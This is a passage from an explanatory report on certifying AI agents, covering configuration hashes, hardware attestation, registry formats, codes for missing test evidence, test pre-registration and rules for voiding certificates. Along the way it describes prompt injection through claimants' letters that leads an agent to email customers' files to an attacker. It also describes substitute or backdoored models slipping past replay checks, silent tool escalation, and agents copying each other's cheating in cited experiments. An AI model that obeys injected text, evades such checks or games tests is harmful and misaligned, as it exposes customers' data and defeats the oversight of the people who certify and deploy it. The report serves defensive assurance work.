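Zhou leaves the agent's memory and current conversation out of the hash because they change constantly. An agent that has just read a malicious instruction in a claimant's letter therefore has the same hash as before. A mismatch can also occur when the operator has done nothing wrong. The agent would need the smaller insurer's policy wording to settle its claims, and adding that wording to the instructions would change the hash. Keeping the wording in a separate file would preserve the hash, but the hash would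 then not cover the text that determines what the agent pays.

An operator might also want to keep its tool list secret from competitors. Zhou describes a signature scheme that lets an agent prove its tools match the certified ones without revealing them. Verification then takes about 14 milliseconds, which is still negligible compared with the time an agent needs to read a claim.

Hardware attestation makes it harder for the operator to lie about which software is running. Some processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment. When software loads there, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The smaller insurer can compare that hash with the one the laboratory recorded during the trial. Allen and colleagues explain that a certificate of this kind can show that a particular program produced an output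 from a particular input. They note that people sometimes suspect organisations of running a different program from the one they claim to run.

Attestation covers only the software inside the protected area. The claims agent's own program might run there while its model runs elsewhere, and Zhou reports that most companies offering models over the internet don't provide such hardware. Zhou warns that an attested agent can still pick up new tools unless something else prevents it. The insurer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

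A verifier without special hardware can replay some of the agent's earlier work on the declared model and compare the answers. Zhou calculates, at 99% confidence, that a substitute model whose answers match on 50 independent prompts would differ on at most about 9% of similar prompts, and one whose answers match on 500 would differ on under 1%. This limit doesn't cover a model that misbehaves only in response to a secret phrase an attacker has planted.

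Replay also works poorly for models that word their answers differently each time. On Zhou's scale, where 1 means identical text, repeated answers scored 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. To allow for rewording, Zhou sets the pass mark for prose at 0.10. But answers from different companies' models scored 0.114 on average, so a substitute could often pass. Zhou calls 0.114 "well below" the pass mark, although it is above it. Zhou also combines four measures of similarity, which may separate the models better.

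Xu and colleagues suggest two checks when an agent is about to be used. The verifier can give the agent a small new task that requires certain tools, which shows that the agent is online and the tools work. It can also compare hashes of the conversation so far to check that the agent hasn't lost part of it. These checks would help the smaller insurer avoid an agent that has broken down, but a different agent with the same tools could pass both.

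If the claims agent asks another agent to price a repair, the smaller insurer would need evidence about that agent too. Khan points out that the origin of the resulting action then includes both agents and the authority one gave the other. Zhou shows that if nobody can verify one agent's work, the chain of verification breaks for every agent after it. For example, the claims agent could process a false repair price correctly and still pay too much.

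The smaller insurer could avoid much of this by running a short test of its own. It could give the agent 50 claims that experienced adjusters have already settled, and treat six or more serious errors as a warning. If the agent still had the 5.2% error rate from the trial, this would give a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the error rate had risen to 20%, the insurer would notice about 95% of the time. It would catch a rise to 8% only about a fifth of the time, so the test is useful mainly for detecting large increases in errors.

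### What existing formats carry

Several formats already describe agents to strangers, but none holds everything in the claims agent's record.

| Format | Main contents | Test evidence | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card | Skills, address and login methods | None from outsiders | The provider writes it |
| NANDA AgentFacts | The same, plus signed claims and performance figures | A score, an auditor and a link to evidence | The example gives no scale or sample size |
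| AgentDID sample credential | A benchmark result | Scores, a link to the report and a hash of the data | No number of trials, payer or exclusions |
| ERC-8004 | Public registers of identity, feedback and validation | A validator's verdict | Almost anyone can add identities and feedback |
| ATEP draft | Sessions, success rate and trust tier | None | No model version |

A2A, a protocol from Google, lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card at a standard web address. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, explain that the card declares what the agent can do and how to log in to it, while ordinary web encryption confirms which server is answering. This is enough for other agents to contact it, but an agent can exaggerate its abilities. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis in which the security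 firm Trustwave found that a malicious agent could win most of the tasks through what it advertised on its card, without faking its identity.

NANDA, a project led from MIT, adds signed claims about an agent in a format called AgentFacts. Its sample entry gives a Salesforce translation agent a performance score of 4.8, but leaves out the scale and what the score measures. The entry names the auditor as "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", which sounds more like a program than an organisation. It also lists Salesforce as the issuer of a certificate at the level "verified". In ISO's terms this would be a declaration by the provider, although the field is called "certification". The format also allows outside auditors, and Raskar and colleagues intend verifiers to choose which issuers they accept.

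The sample credential in *AgentDID* is the closest of the five to an evaluation record. It lists a benchmark and its version, an overall score, four partial scores and a link to a full report. The issuer also tests whether the agent's tools work. To check the model, it asks for new text and looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model's maker builds into its output. But the smaller insurer can learn little about the agent's performance on claims from a general benchmark, and it can't work out how precise the scores are without the number of tasks.

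Ethereum's *ERC-8004* puts its three registers on a blockchain, a public database that many computers maintain together. One register is for validation, in which a checker examines an agent's work and posts a verdict from 0 to 100. This is the natural place for a test result, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three blockchains until May 13, 2026, and found no confirmed use of the validation register on any of them. It also found that only 3% to 15% of registered agents had a valid description and at least one working service address.

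The feedback register is heavily used but unreliable. According to an updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), only 21,872 addresses had written its 505,567 entries on 16 blockchains by September 1, 2026. A single address had written all the feedback on one of those blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as likely to be a few people posing as many. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

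The numbers in the register aren't comparable either. Ethereum's text describes feedback scores from 0 to 100, but the registers in use accept any number with a free-text label, so a 99 could be a customer's rating or the percentage of time the agent was online. According to Ethereum's text, the system cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

### Track records and test results

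The ATEP draft describes evidence that summarises an agent's past work instead of a test. The platform where the agent worked calculates the figures from logs that nobody is supposed to edit, and signs the result. The draft's example agent completed 119 of 127 sessions, a success rate of 93.7%. If the sessions were independent, the true success rate is probably between 88% and 97%.

A track record comes from ordinary work, so a developer can't tune the agent to a known set of questions. It can also grow to thousands of cases at little cost and reveal problems that no tester thought of.

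However, a finished session isn't necessarily a correct one. If the claims agent pays a customer $3,000 for damage worth $1,000, the log shows a completed claim and the customer has no reason to complain, but the graders in the trial would have recorded a serious error. An operator can also build a good record by giving its agent easy jobs, whereas a tester can insist on difficult ones.

Stone's ATEP draft bases its default trust tiers on the number of sessions, with no minimum success rate. An agent needs 50 sessions and a cryptographic key to become "verified", so it could fail all 50 and still qualify. The platform never lowers a tier automatically, but an administrator can. The highest tier, which lets browser agents make purchases in the draft's example, requires 200 sessions and a manual review. Buyers would do better to rely on the success rate instead of the tier.

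The format also has no field for the model version, so a passport might combine 100 sessions on a good model with 27 on a worse replacement. A track record would be more useful if it started a new count for each version and listed who judged the outcomes. The smaller insurer would then want both the trial, to find errors that customers don't report, and the track record, to show how the agent has behaved since.

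### The case for and against a single score

A buyer choosing among 1,000 agents can't read every full record. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a proposal that builds on ERC-8004, includes five types of security check and a single risk score from 0 to 100 for easy comparison. Software can sort agents by such a score, and a small business can understand it without hiring an expert. A single score can also prevent a supplier with a dozen results from advertising only the best one.

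The sample credential in *AgentDID* shows what a single score leaves out. Its overall score of 0.785 is the plain average of the four partial scores:

| Skill | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning household tasks | 0.82 |
| Online shopping | 0.75 |
| Using a computer's operating system | 0.68 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 0.89 |

A rival that scored 0.785 on all four would tie with this agent overall but be over ten points better at operating a computer. A company that wanted an agent to manage its servers should choose the rival, but it couldn't tell that from the overall score.

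An average also rewards developers for making the easiest improvement. Raising the puzzle score from 0.89 to 0.97 would add 0.02 to the total, as much as raising the operating-system score from 0.68 to 0.76. If the puzzle score is easier to raise, developers will work on that. Averages are even less suitable for safety, because a high score for politeness could make up for leaking customers' files.

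The weights also depend on the buyer. An insurer cares a lot about wrong payments and very little about online shopping, so no issuer can choose one set of weights that suits everyone.

A summary score is most useful as a first filter, with a link to the records behind it. Buyers could calculate their own scores from the same records and set a minimum for each serious risk, so that a high score elsewhere could not hide a dangerous weakness. The smaller insurer could exclude any agent that nobody has tested against fraud and prompt injection, then rank the rest by their rate of serious errors. This would exclude the claims agent until someone had run those tests.

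## How should a passport show that evidence is missing?

A passport should give a reason for every piece of evidence it lacks, because a blank can mean that nobody has tested the agent, that the agent failed, or that the test is still running. Health records and lists of software components already use codes for missing information, and a passport could borrow some of them. Getting a company to use the codes honestly is harder when a blank would look better than the real reason.

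An empty prompt injection field in the claims agent's passport could have at least eight explanations. Perhaps nobody has run a test, or the agent failed one. The insurer may be keeping a result private, or a test may be under way. An old result may have expired, or the laboratory may have revoked it. The test may not apply because the agent never reads text from outsiders, or there may be no agreed test to run. The smaller insurer might wait a month for a test in progress, but it should keep the agent away from claimants' letters if the agent has failed.

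### How other fields label a gap

In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information, "None" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist, and "Not applicable" when a field is irrelevant to an agent. But they instructed annotators to write "None found" only if they were confident that the information did not exist, and "UNSURE" if it might exist somewhere. A reader who knew only one definition of "None found" could misjudge how hard someone had looked, so each code in a passport needs a single definition.

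Hospitals need finer distinctions, because a doctor who finds no potassium level in a patient's record needs to know whether the patient refused the blood test, the laboratory hasn't finished, or nobody ordered it. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019), a list of codes from the main standards body for exchanging health data, has separate entries for these cases. "Not performed" means that nobody did the test, and "temporarily unknown" means that the value may still arrive. "Asked but declined" means that the source refused to answer, and "asked but unknown" means that the source didn't know.

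The last two would suit agents, because no single company knows everything about an agent. If the insurer asked the model's maker for its test results and the maker refused, the passport could record the refusal. The smaller insurer would then know whom to press for an answer.

HL7 also has a code, "masked", for information withheld for privacy or security. HL7 warns that using the code may itself breach confidentiality. For instance, a masked HIV result reveals that the patient took the test.

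Software lists may also be incomplete. After researchers disclosed a serious flaw in a component called Log4j in 2021, many companies needed weeks to find out whether they used it, as Khan recalls. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a program's components so that a company can check quickly. But the absence of Log4j from the list is reassuring only if the list includes every component.

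NTIA's *The Minimum Elements*, the US government's 2021 guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs), makes declaring "known unknowns" a basic requirement. Cybellum's *NTIA Guide* explains that the supplier has to say whether its list of components and their subcomponents is complete. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* replaced that guidance in July 2026. According to the software company FOSSA, the new version calls for suppliers to list all components, however deeply nested, and to identify unknown information explicitly. Other SBOM guidance, summarised by Covington & Burling, separates missing data from data that doesn't apply, and allows a supplier to redact a component only when a contract forbids disclosure.

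### Eight codes for a passport

A passport could use one code for each of the eight explanations. Only some of them have an equivalent in health records, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Code | Meaning | Nearest HL7 code | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| not-tested | Nobody has run this test on this agent | Not performed | Nobody completely |
| failed | The agent missed the pass mark | None | The tester |
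| withheld | A result exists, but the holder won't show it | Masked | The tester |
| in-progress | A test has started | Temporarily unknown | The tester |
| expired | The last result is out of date | None | Anyone who has the old record |
| revoked | The issuer has withdrawn the result | None | The issuer, through its status list |
| not-applicable | The agent cannot do what the test covers | Not applicable | Anyone who can check its tools |
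| no-standard | No agreed test exists | None | Standards bodies |

If a passport gave only a code, a company could let a failed result lapse and then report it as "expired", which sounds harmless. An expired entry should include the original result, and a revoked one should give the issuer's reason for withdrawing it. A failure should link to a full evaluation record, just as a pass does. An "in-progress" entry needs a due date, or a company could leave it in place for years.

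Here is how the codes might look in the claims agent's passport in December 2026. The details are invented.

| Evidence | Entry | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors on ordinary claims | Passed | 5.2%, against 5.0% for staff |
| Storm claims | not-tested | No test planned |
| Deliberate fraud | in-progress | Result due January 29 |
| Prompt injection | failed | 6 of 200 attacks succeeded; the limit was 2 |
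| Leaks of customers' files | withheld | Customers can ask for the report |
| Security of the operator's systems | expired | Passed; lapsed on September 30 |
| Invented facts | revoked | The test questions had leaked |
| Unsafe computer code | not-applicable | The agent has no tool for writing or running code |
| Politeness to claimants | no-standard | The operator's own survey is attached |

If the passport showed only current passes, eight of these nine rows would be blank. With the codes, the smaller insurer can see that the agent is not ready for claimants' letters and that the fraud result will arrive in January, and it knows to ask for the report on leaks. The passport should also state whether the insurer has listed every test it knows of, as a software supplier does for components.

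### Why silence should look bad

An economic argument suggests that companies will fill in most of these fields voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose five suppliers have agents with test scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each supplier can either show its score or say nothing. If they all say nothing, buyers assume an average score of 3, so the suppliers with a 4 and a 5 gain by showing theirs. Buyers then expect an average of 2 from the remaining three, so the supplier with a 3 shows its score. The last two average 1.5, so the supplier with a 2 shows its score too. Only the supplier with a 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score from its silence.

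Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on several conditions. Buyers must be able to verify the scores, because otherwise sellers may lie. Undercover BBC reporters, for example, caught 27 food businesses misleading the public about their hygiene ratings. Signed records would make agents' scores much harder to fake. Showing a score must also cost little, which is true once the test is finished, though running the test may be expensive. Buyers must also know that the seller has a score, and draw the right conclusion when the seller doesn't show it.

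*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested whether people do draw that conclusion. At Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds of a game in pairs. In each round, one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and had to either report it truthfully or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

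| Secret number | Senders who should report it, in theory | Senders who did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no difference | 11% |
| 2 | 100% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 100% | Over 80% |
| 4 or 5 | 100% | About 95% |

Unravelling started but stopped early, because receivers were too trusting. In theory, a receiver who saw no number should have guessed 1. Without feedback, receivers guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it. Receivers understood that senders hid 1s, but they underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s, and so overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3. In one version without feedback, they thought senders reported 28% of 2s, when the true figure was 43%.

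The mistake persisted when players played both roles and when they were paid ten times as much. Showing them how often everyone had reported each number didn't help either. But when players learned the true number after every round, the receivers' guesses were almost right by the last 15 rounds.

A company that buys agents will seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells it the hidden result afterwards. Professional buyers might be more suspicious than students, and Jin and colleagues caution against applying the size of the effect to other settings. Buyers could also set a rule in their purchasing software, such as counting a blank as a failure, instead of relying on intuition.

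### Clean restaurants that hide their grades

Restaurant inspections suggest that this rule would often be wrong about voluntary disclosures. In October 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began offering restaurants a hygiene grade from A to D. Inspectors arrived unannounced and, before looking at anything, asked the manager whether to calculate a grade and post it online. If the manager declined, the county's website showed "not participating" instead of a grade.

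Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied about 65,000 of these inspections in *Incomplete Disclosure* (2016). The full list of violations was always online, so they could work out the grade each restaurant had turned down. Managers agreed to a grade in 58% of inspections. As the theory predicts, better restaurants agreed more often, with 66% of A restaurants, 49% of B restaurants and 30% of C and D restaurants doing so. Yet 49% of those that declined would have received an A, so a customer who assumed the worst about them would have avoided many clean kitchens.

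The cleanest restaurants were also less likely to disclose their grade than those that only just earned an A (60% against 67%). Bederson and colleagues think some of them were countersignalling, which means withholding good news to avoid seeming to need it. A restaurant with excellent reviews can do this, while an ordinary one needs the A to stand out from the Bs. A famous AI company might likewise skip a certificate that a start-up is eager to display. But some managers may have been away when the inspector called, or may not have wanted to decide.

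Food hygiene stickers in the UK show a similar pattern. Every inspected business gets a rating from 0 to 5, which anyone can look up, but only Wales and Northern Ireland require businesses to display it. In late 2025, auditors for the Food Standards Agency posed as customers and found stickers at 95% of businesses in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England. In England, 81% of businesses with a 5 displayed it, compared with 51% of those with a 4 and 29% of those with a 3.

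In England, about 3% of businesses have a rating of 2 or lower, and 82% of those show no sticker, so they make up roughly 8% of the businesses without one. If 77% of English businesses have the top rating of 5, as in the agency's survey of all three countries, then so do about half of those without a sticker. A missing sticker should make a customer more cautious, but it is weak evidence of a dirty kitchen.

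An old sticker can mislead more than a missing one. The agency also sent auditors to 413 English businesses with ratings of 0 to 2. They found stickers at 71, only one of which was valid. Most of these businesses seemed to be showing a rating from an earlier inspection. An agent's supplier could also show an old pass, so the buyer's software should look up the latest entry rather than accept whichever record the agent presents.

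### When nobody knows who took the test

A missing result is even harder to interpret for an agent than for a restaurant, because restaurant inspections are mandatory, while many agents have never been tested. Suppose that out of 100 agents, 50 are untested, 30 passed and 20 failed, and that passports show only the passes. Of the 70 agents with no result shown, 20 (29%) failed and 50 (71%) were never tested.

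This gives honest suppliers a reason to admit that evidence is missing. If untested agents would pass as often as tested ones, 60% of the time, then 30 of the 70 silent agents, or 43%, would pass. A supplier who could convince buyers that its agent was untested rather than failed would raise their estimate of its chance of passing from 43% to 60%. The 60% figure may be generous, since careless developers are probably more likely to skip the test.

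However, a supplier whose agent failed would also want to write "not-tested". If all 20 did so, buyers would learn no more from the code than from a blank. Punishing false entries would deter some suppliers, but someone would first have to find out that the test took place.

### Registering a test before it starts

Medicine had the same problem with unpublished drug trials. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with what medical journals had published by 2008. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive. Turner's team could find the missing trials only because the companies had registered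 them with the FDA in advance.

Leading medical journals have required public registration since 2005, and American law has required it for many trials since 2007. A public register for agent tests could work like this:

1. Before a test, the laboratory registers the agent, its operator, the standard, the number of trials, the pass mark and the date when the result is due.
2. The laboratory runs the test.
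3. By the due date, it posts a pass, a failure, or a reason for stopping early.
4. If it posts nothing, the register marks the result as overdue.

The laboratory could register a hash of the test file instead of revealing its questions, and an auditor could later check the file against the hash.

In the example with 100 agents, the register would list all 20 failures, and buyers would know that the 50 agents without an entry were untested. A developer that ran the same 3,000-trial test five times to get one clean result would have five entries. If the developers of half the failed agents had avoided the register, 10 of the 60 agents without an entry would have failed. That is 17%, down from 29%, but buyers still could not tell which ones had failed.

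Certifiers could close much of that gap by refusing to count any test that the laboratory didn't register beforehand. A developer would then have to register before it knew the result, as Maricopa's restaurants had to choose before the inspection. Registration also lets people see when a promised result hasn't been reported. When Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked American trials in 2020, only 41% had reported results within the legal deadline, but anyone could see which were late.

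### What a holder can still leave out

A register can't show tests that a developer runs privately. The insurer could rehearse the fraud test ten times and register only when it expected to pass. This does little harm if the official test uses new cases, because the agent still has to pass it. Rehearsing on the official cases does more harm, because the agent may learn only the answers.

The holder of a passport also chooses which signed records to present. The signatures show that those records are genuine, but not whether any others are missing. A buyer should therefore search the register or ask for a laboratory-signed index of every record on the agent. Even then, the insurer could rename a failed agent "HomeClaims 4" and start with a clean history. Searching by operator as well as by agent would reveal the earlier failure.

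A passport may have no field for some evidence. If nobody thought to list "pressures claimants into accepting less" as a risk, the passport will contain neither a result nor a code for it. FOSSA notes that users can treat an unlisted component as absent only if coverage is comprehensive, but no list of an agent's possible failures will ever be comprehensive. Buyers should be able to add their own fields and ask for an entry.

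### Does this punish honesty?

A supplier that fills in the codes honestly may lose customers to one that leaves them blank. Newcomers would suffer most. A start-up with a better agent might still have five entries marked "not-tested" beside an established rival's five passes, and it may not be able to pay for the tests until it has customers.

Some of that disadvantage is fair, because an untested agent is a bigger risk. But buyers who reject every passport with a gap may end up with no passports. A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, raises the same issue about software lists: would buyers rather have incomplete lists from a few suppliers or none from anyone? A buyer can also limit what an agent does instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. The smaller insurer could let an untested agent draft decisions for staff to approve, which would also produce evidence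 about it.

The best way to protect honest suppliers is to require every supplier to answer. In the Food Standards Agency's main audit, 16 of 19 low-rated businesses displayed a sticker in Wales, where the law requires it, compared with one of 20 in England, where it doesn't. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. A marketplace for agents could impose the same rule without a new law by refusing passports that contain blanks. Its software could also rank a blank below every code, even "failed", so that suppliers never gain by leaving one.

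A passport needs a code that distinguishes new agents from bad ones. Britain's hygiene scheme has an "awaiting inspection" sticker for businesses without a rating, and an "in-progress" code with a due date could do the same for agents. The code would need checking, though, since the auditors found four businesses that still displayed the sticker after receiving a rating.

Codes for missing evidence would help a buyer decide what to let an agent do, but better information may not reduce accidents. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined an influential study that credited Los Angeles's restaurant grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, and found that the result doesn't hold up with better data and methods.

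Attackers could also read the codes. They could use an entry such as "prompt injection: failed" to decide where to start. Staufer and colleagues considered a similar risk and decided to publish, partly because everything in their Index was already public. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to a passport, which could reveal a weakness for the first time. The supplier could show its security results only to customers who log in, and mark them "withheld" for everyone else. It would have to withhold passes as well as failures, because otherwise attackers could infer a failure from the word "withheld".

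## When does a change to the agent void its certificate?

A certificate should stop applying when a change to the agent could alter the test result or let the agent do something the test did not cover. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors have no consensus on which changes should trigger a new certification, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material. Khan wants the passport signed again after each material change, so the amount of work it creates would depend on how "material" is defined.

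### What can change after the test

The claims agent finished its trial in September 2026. Within a few months, any of these could be different:

| What changes | Example | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model replaces the one in the trial | The model's maker |
| Instructions | "Settle claims under $200 without a receipt" | The insurer |
| Tools | The agent can now send emails | The insurer |
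| Memory | The agent has learned to trust a certain roofer's invoices | The agent, as it works |
| Permissions | The payment limit rises from $5,000 to $20,000 | The insurer |
| Filters | Software that blocks suspicious letters becomes less strict | The platform |
| Outside data | Repair prices go up | The company that sells the price list |
| The standard | A new version adds a fraud test | The standards body |

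The insurer may not learn of a change by the model's maker or the platform unless its contracts require notice. A new version of the standard does not change the agent itself, so the certificate can continue to name the old version and expire after a transition period.

### How safe parts can make an unsafe agent

Brundage and colleagues call it "configuration drift" when changes around a model make an audit out of date even though the model is the same. Loosening a filter can be enough to cause this, as can a rule that sends some users to a different model at certain times of day. An audit can also be wrong from the start if the auditors examined a trial setup that differs from what customers use.

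Testing each part separately does not show that the whole is safe, either. Suppose the insurer has a second agent that reads claimants' letters, looks up their files and writes summaries for staff. It cannot send anything or make payments. When a letter contains hidden instructions, the agent follows them 3% of the time, but the worst result is a misleading summary, which staff can check against the letter.

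The insurer then adds an email tool so that the agent can acknowledge each letter. Although the tool works correctly, an instruction hidden in a letter can now make the agent email another customer's file to an attacker. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 letters has a 95% chance of getting at least one file.

Neither the model nor the tool has become worse. If a laboratory repeated its old test, hidden instructions would still fool the agent 3% of the time. That result would look reassuring, but the laboratory also has to assess what the agent can do once it has been fooled.

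The same reasoning can work in an agent's favour. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls can keep an agent's risk low even when its underlying model has worrying abilities.

### Retesting and monitoring

The simplest policy is to retest at fixed intervals, as AIUC-1 does every quarter. Fixed dates make planning easy and leave little room for dispute. But if the insurer changes its agent every week, about a dozen untested versions will run between tests.

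A second policy is to retest after certain events. Under Common Criteria, the scheme for certifying security products, a maker can describe a change in an impact analysis report. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* defines a "maintained" product as a changed version that has gone through this process and keeps the original certificate. A major change needs a new evaluation. This policy avoids repeating a long evaluation for a trivial change, but the maker writes the report and would pay for a new evaluation, so it has a reason to understate the change.

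Small changes can also add up. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's Common Criteria scheme, tells makers to check the total change from the product it first certified as well as the change from the last version.

Zhou's much stricter rule blocks an agent whenever its tools no longer match its certificate. It would catch a coding agent that picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace, a change Zhou calls "silent capability escalation". It would also block an agent if one of its tools got a new version number because someone corrected a spelling mistake.

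The third policy is continuous monitoring. Software can detect a new tool almost at once, but a change in behaviour takes longer to detect. Suppose adjusters check 50 of the claims agent's 500 decisions each week, and its serious-error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. If eight errors in a week set off an alarm, the insurer will take about eight weeks on average to notice, during which the agent will make about 200 extra serious errors. If six errors set off the alarm, the average falls to under three weeks, but the insurer will get about two false alarms a year.

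These policies work best together. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring settings and behaviour continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and a material change would automatically flag or downgrade it until an auditor reviewed the change.

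### Approving changes in advance

The fourth policy is to approve a range of changes before anyone makes them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains why medical regulators needed this option. The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but AI devices are expected to change.

With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a list of future changes along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

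1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it may happen, and whether it will reach every device.
2. The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining, tests and pass marks, and how the maker will tell users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The new version may miss slightly more emergencies than the original, within a fixed margin. Because every version is compared with the original, small losses cannot add up beyond that margin over successive updates, as they could under clearance by similarity.

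The maker has little room to depart from the plan. If the retrained software also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contained no test for it. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker needs a new application because it carries out a planned change to ventilator software but has to measure the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan.

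For example, the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under an authorised plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the targets set for the original device and do no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

UpDoc, the insulin program, also has a plan. It lets the company add insulin products, connect other glucose monitors, and offer instructions in languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. Every change must pass all the automated tests and leave the dosing logic unchanged. The FDA mentions six categories of change but lists only five, and none of the five covers replacing the language model. To replace it, the company would have to decide whether the switch could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the FDA would require a new application.

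*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan does not permit new uses or unrestricted model replacement. This is a serious limitation for agents, because a new model is one of the changes their operators will want most often. An agent's certifier could be more flexible where mistakes are easy to reverse. For example, it could let the claims agent use any newer model from the same maker that passes a fixed test, though the same rule would be much harder to justify for insulin.

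Few device makers have used these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (2026). Only 43 of the devices (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), and for 72% of the plans, all four elements the researchers looked for were publicly reported. Dabek and colleagues say the low use may be a missed opportunity and that the barriers have not yet been identified. One barrier may be that makers cannot list changes they do not foresee, a problem that *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises about a European proposal for similar plans.

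Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for changes that the provider defined and documented in the first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. Most providers in the high-risk areas the Act lists assess themselves, so the recruitment company could write a broad plan for changes to its own agent and then approve it.

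### A sample rule, applied to three changes

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, has a useful model for sorting changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) takes providers through a series of questions that separate routine changes from larger ones. The larger ones are either "adaptive", meaning that they adjust existing parts, or "transformative", and a change of certification class needs a new assessment. A rule for agents could be simpler:

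| Question, in this order | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the change give the agent a new tool, wider permissions or a new source of text from outsiders? | Certificate suspended until a test covers the change |
| Could the change affect how the agent does its certified job? | Partial retest before the new version goes live |
| Is it any other change? | Record only |

The first change is the weekly update to the claims agent's repair prices. It comes from the same company in the same format, and similar updates arrived during the trial, so the insurer only has to record it.

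The second is a new version of the model, which calls for a partial retest. The laboratory could give the new version 1,600 past claims for which experienced adjusters have already agreed on the correct payment, the same number needed in a shadow deployment to rule out a rise of two percentage points in serious errors. It would compare the results with the original version's answers, which it should have saved in case the model's maker retired that version. If the maker switches models without notice, the certificate should be suspended until the agent passes the retest.

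The third change gives the claims agent an email tool. The laboratory then marks the insurer's certificate as suspended on its status list. The insurer can get the certificate back quickly by removing the tool. To keep the tool, it has to pay specialists to attack the agent with the tool connected.

The rule needs an exception for urgent security fixes, or the insurer would have to keep running an agent with a known flaw while it waited for a retest. FedRAMP excludes routine fixes for vulnerabilities from its definition of a significant change. For agents, the fix could go live immediately, with a retest within a week. The laboratory should also periodically compare the current agent with the original, in case many "record only" changes have added up to a large one.

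### When a certified agent delegates to another

Suppose the claims agent, A, starts asking another company's uncertified agent, B, to price repairs. A's certificate covers B's work only if the trial included the same version of B. Otherwise, B is a new source of outside text, and the sample rule suspends A's certificate.

The difference can be large. Suppose A makes a serious error in 5.2% of claims when it has the right price, and B gets 10% of prices badly wrong. If A never detects B's mistakes and the errors are independent, about 15% of claims will end in a serious error (1 − 0.948 × 0.90).

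Zhou's certificates form a chain in which an agent can pass on only the authority it has. An agent lower in the chain cannot use a model forbidden to the agent above it, or reach more sensitive credentials than that agent can. Each agent can also start only a limited number of further levels of delegation, and the limit falls at every step. A service checks every signature in the chain before it grants access.

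These checks would stop B from gaining powers that A never had, but they do not test whether B prices repairs well. They also compare each agent only with the one above it. If A may make 100 requests an hour, ten agents below it with the same limit could make 1,000 between them, so the service would also need a limit for the whole chain.

A's certificate could name the agents that took part in its test, with their versions, and require A to check their current certificates before every task. If A picks its helpers from an open directory, nobody can list them in advance, so the certificate could instead require any helper to have a current certificate for the task. A person could approve the payment when no such helper is available. A chain of certified agents would still need some testing as a group, since agents can copy each other's cheating, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

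### Is frequent retesting worth the cost?

The main objection is that agents change too often for certification to be practical. Testing every change would make it very expensive, but if most changes go untested, the certificate will describe a version of the agent that no longer exists.

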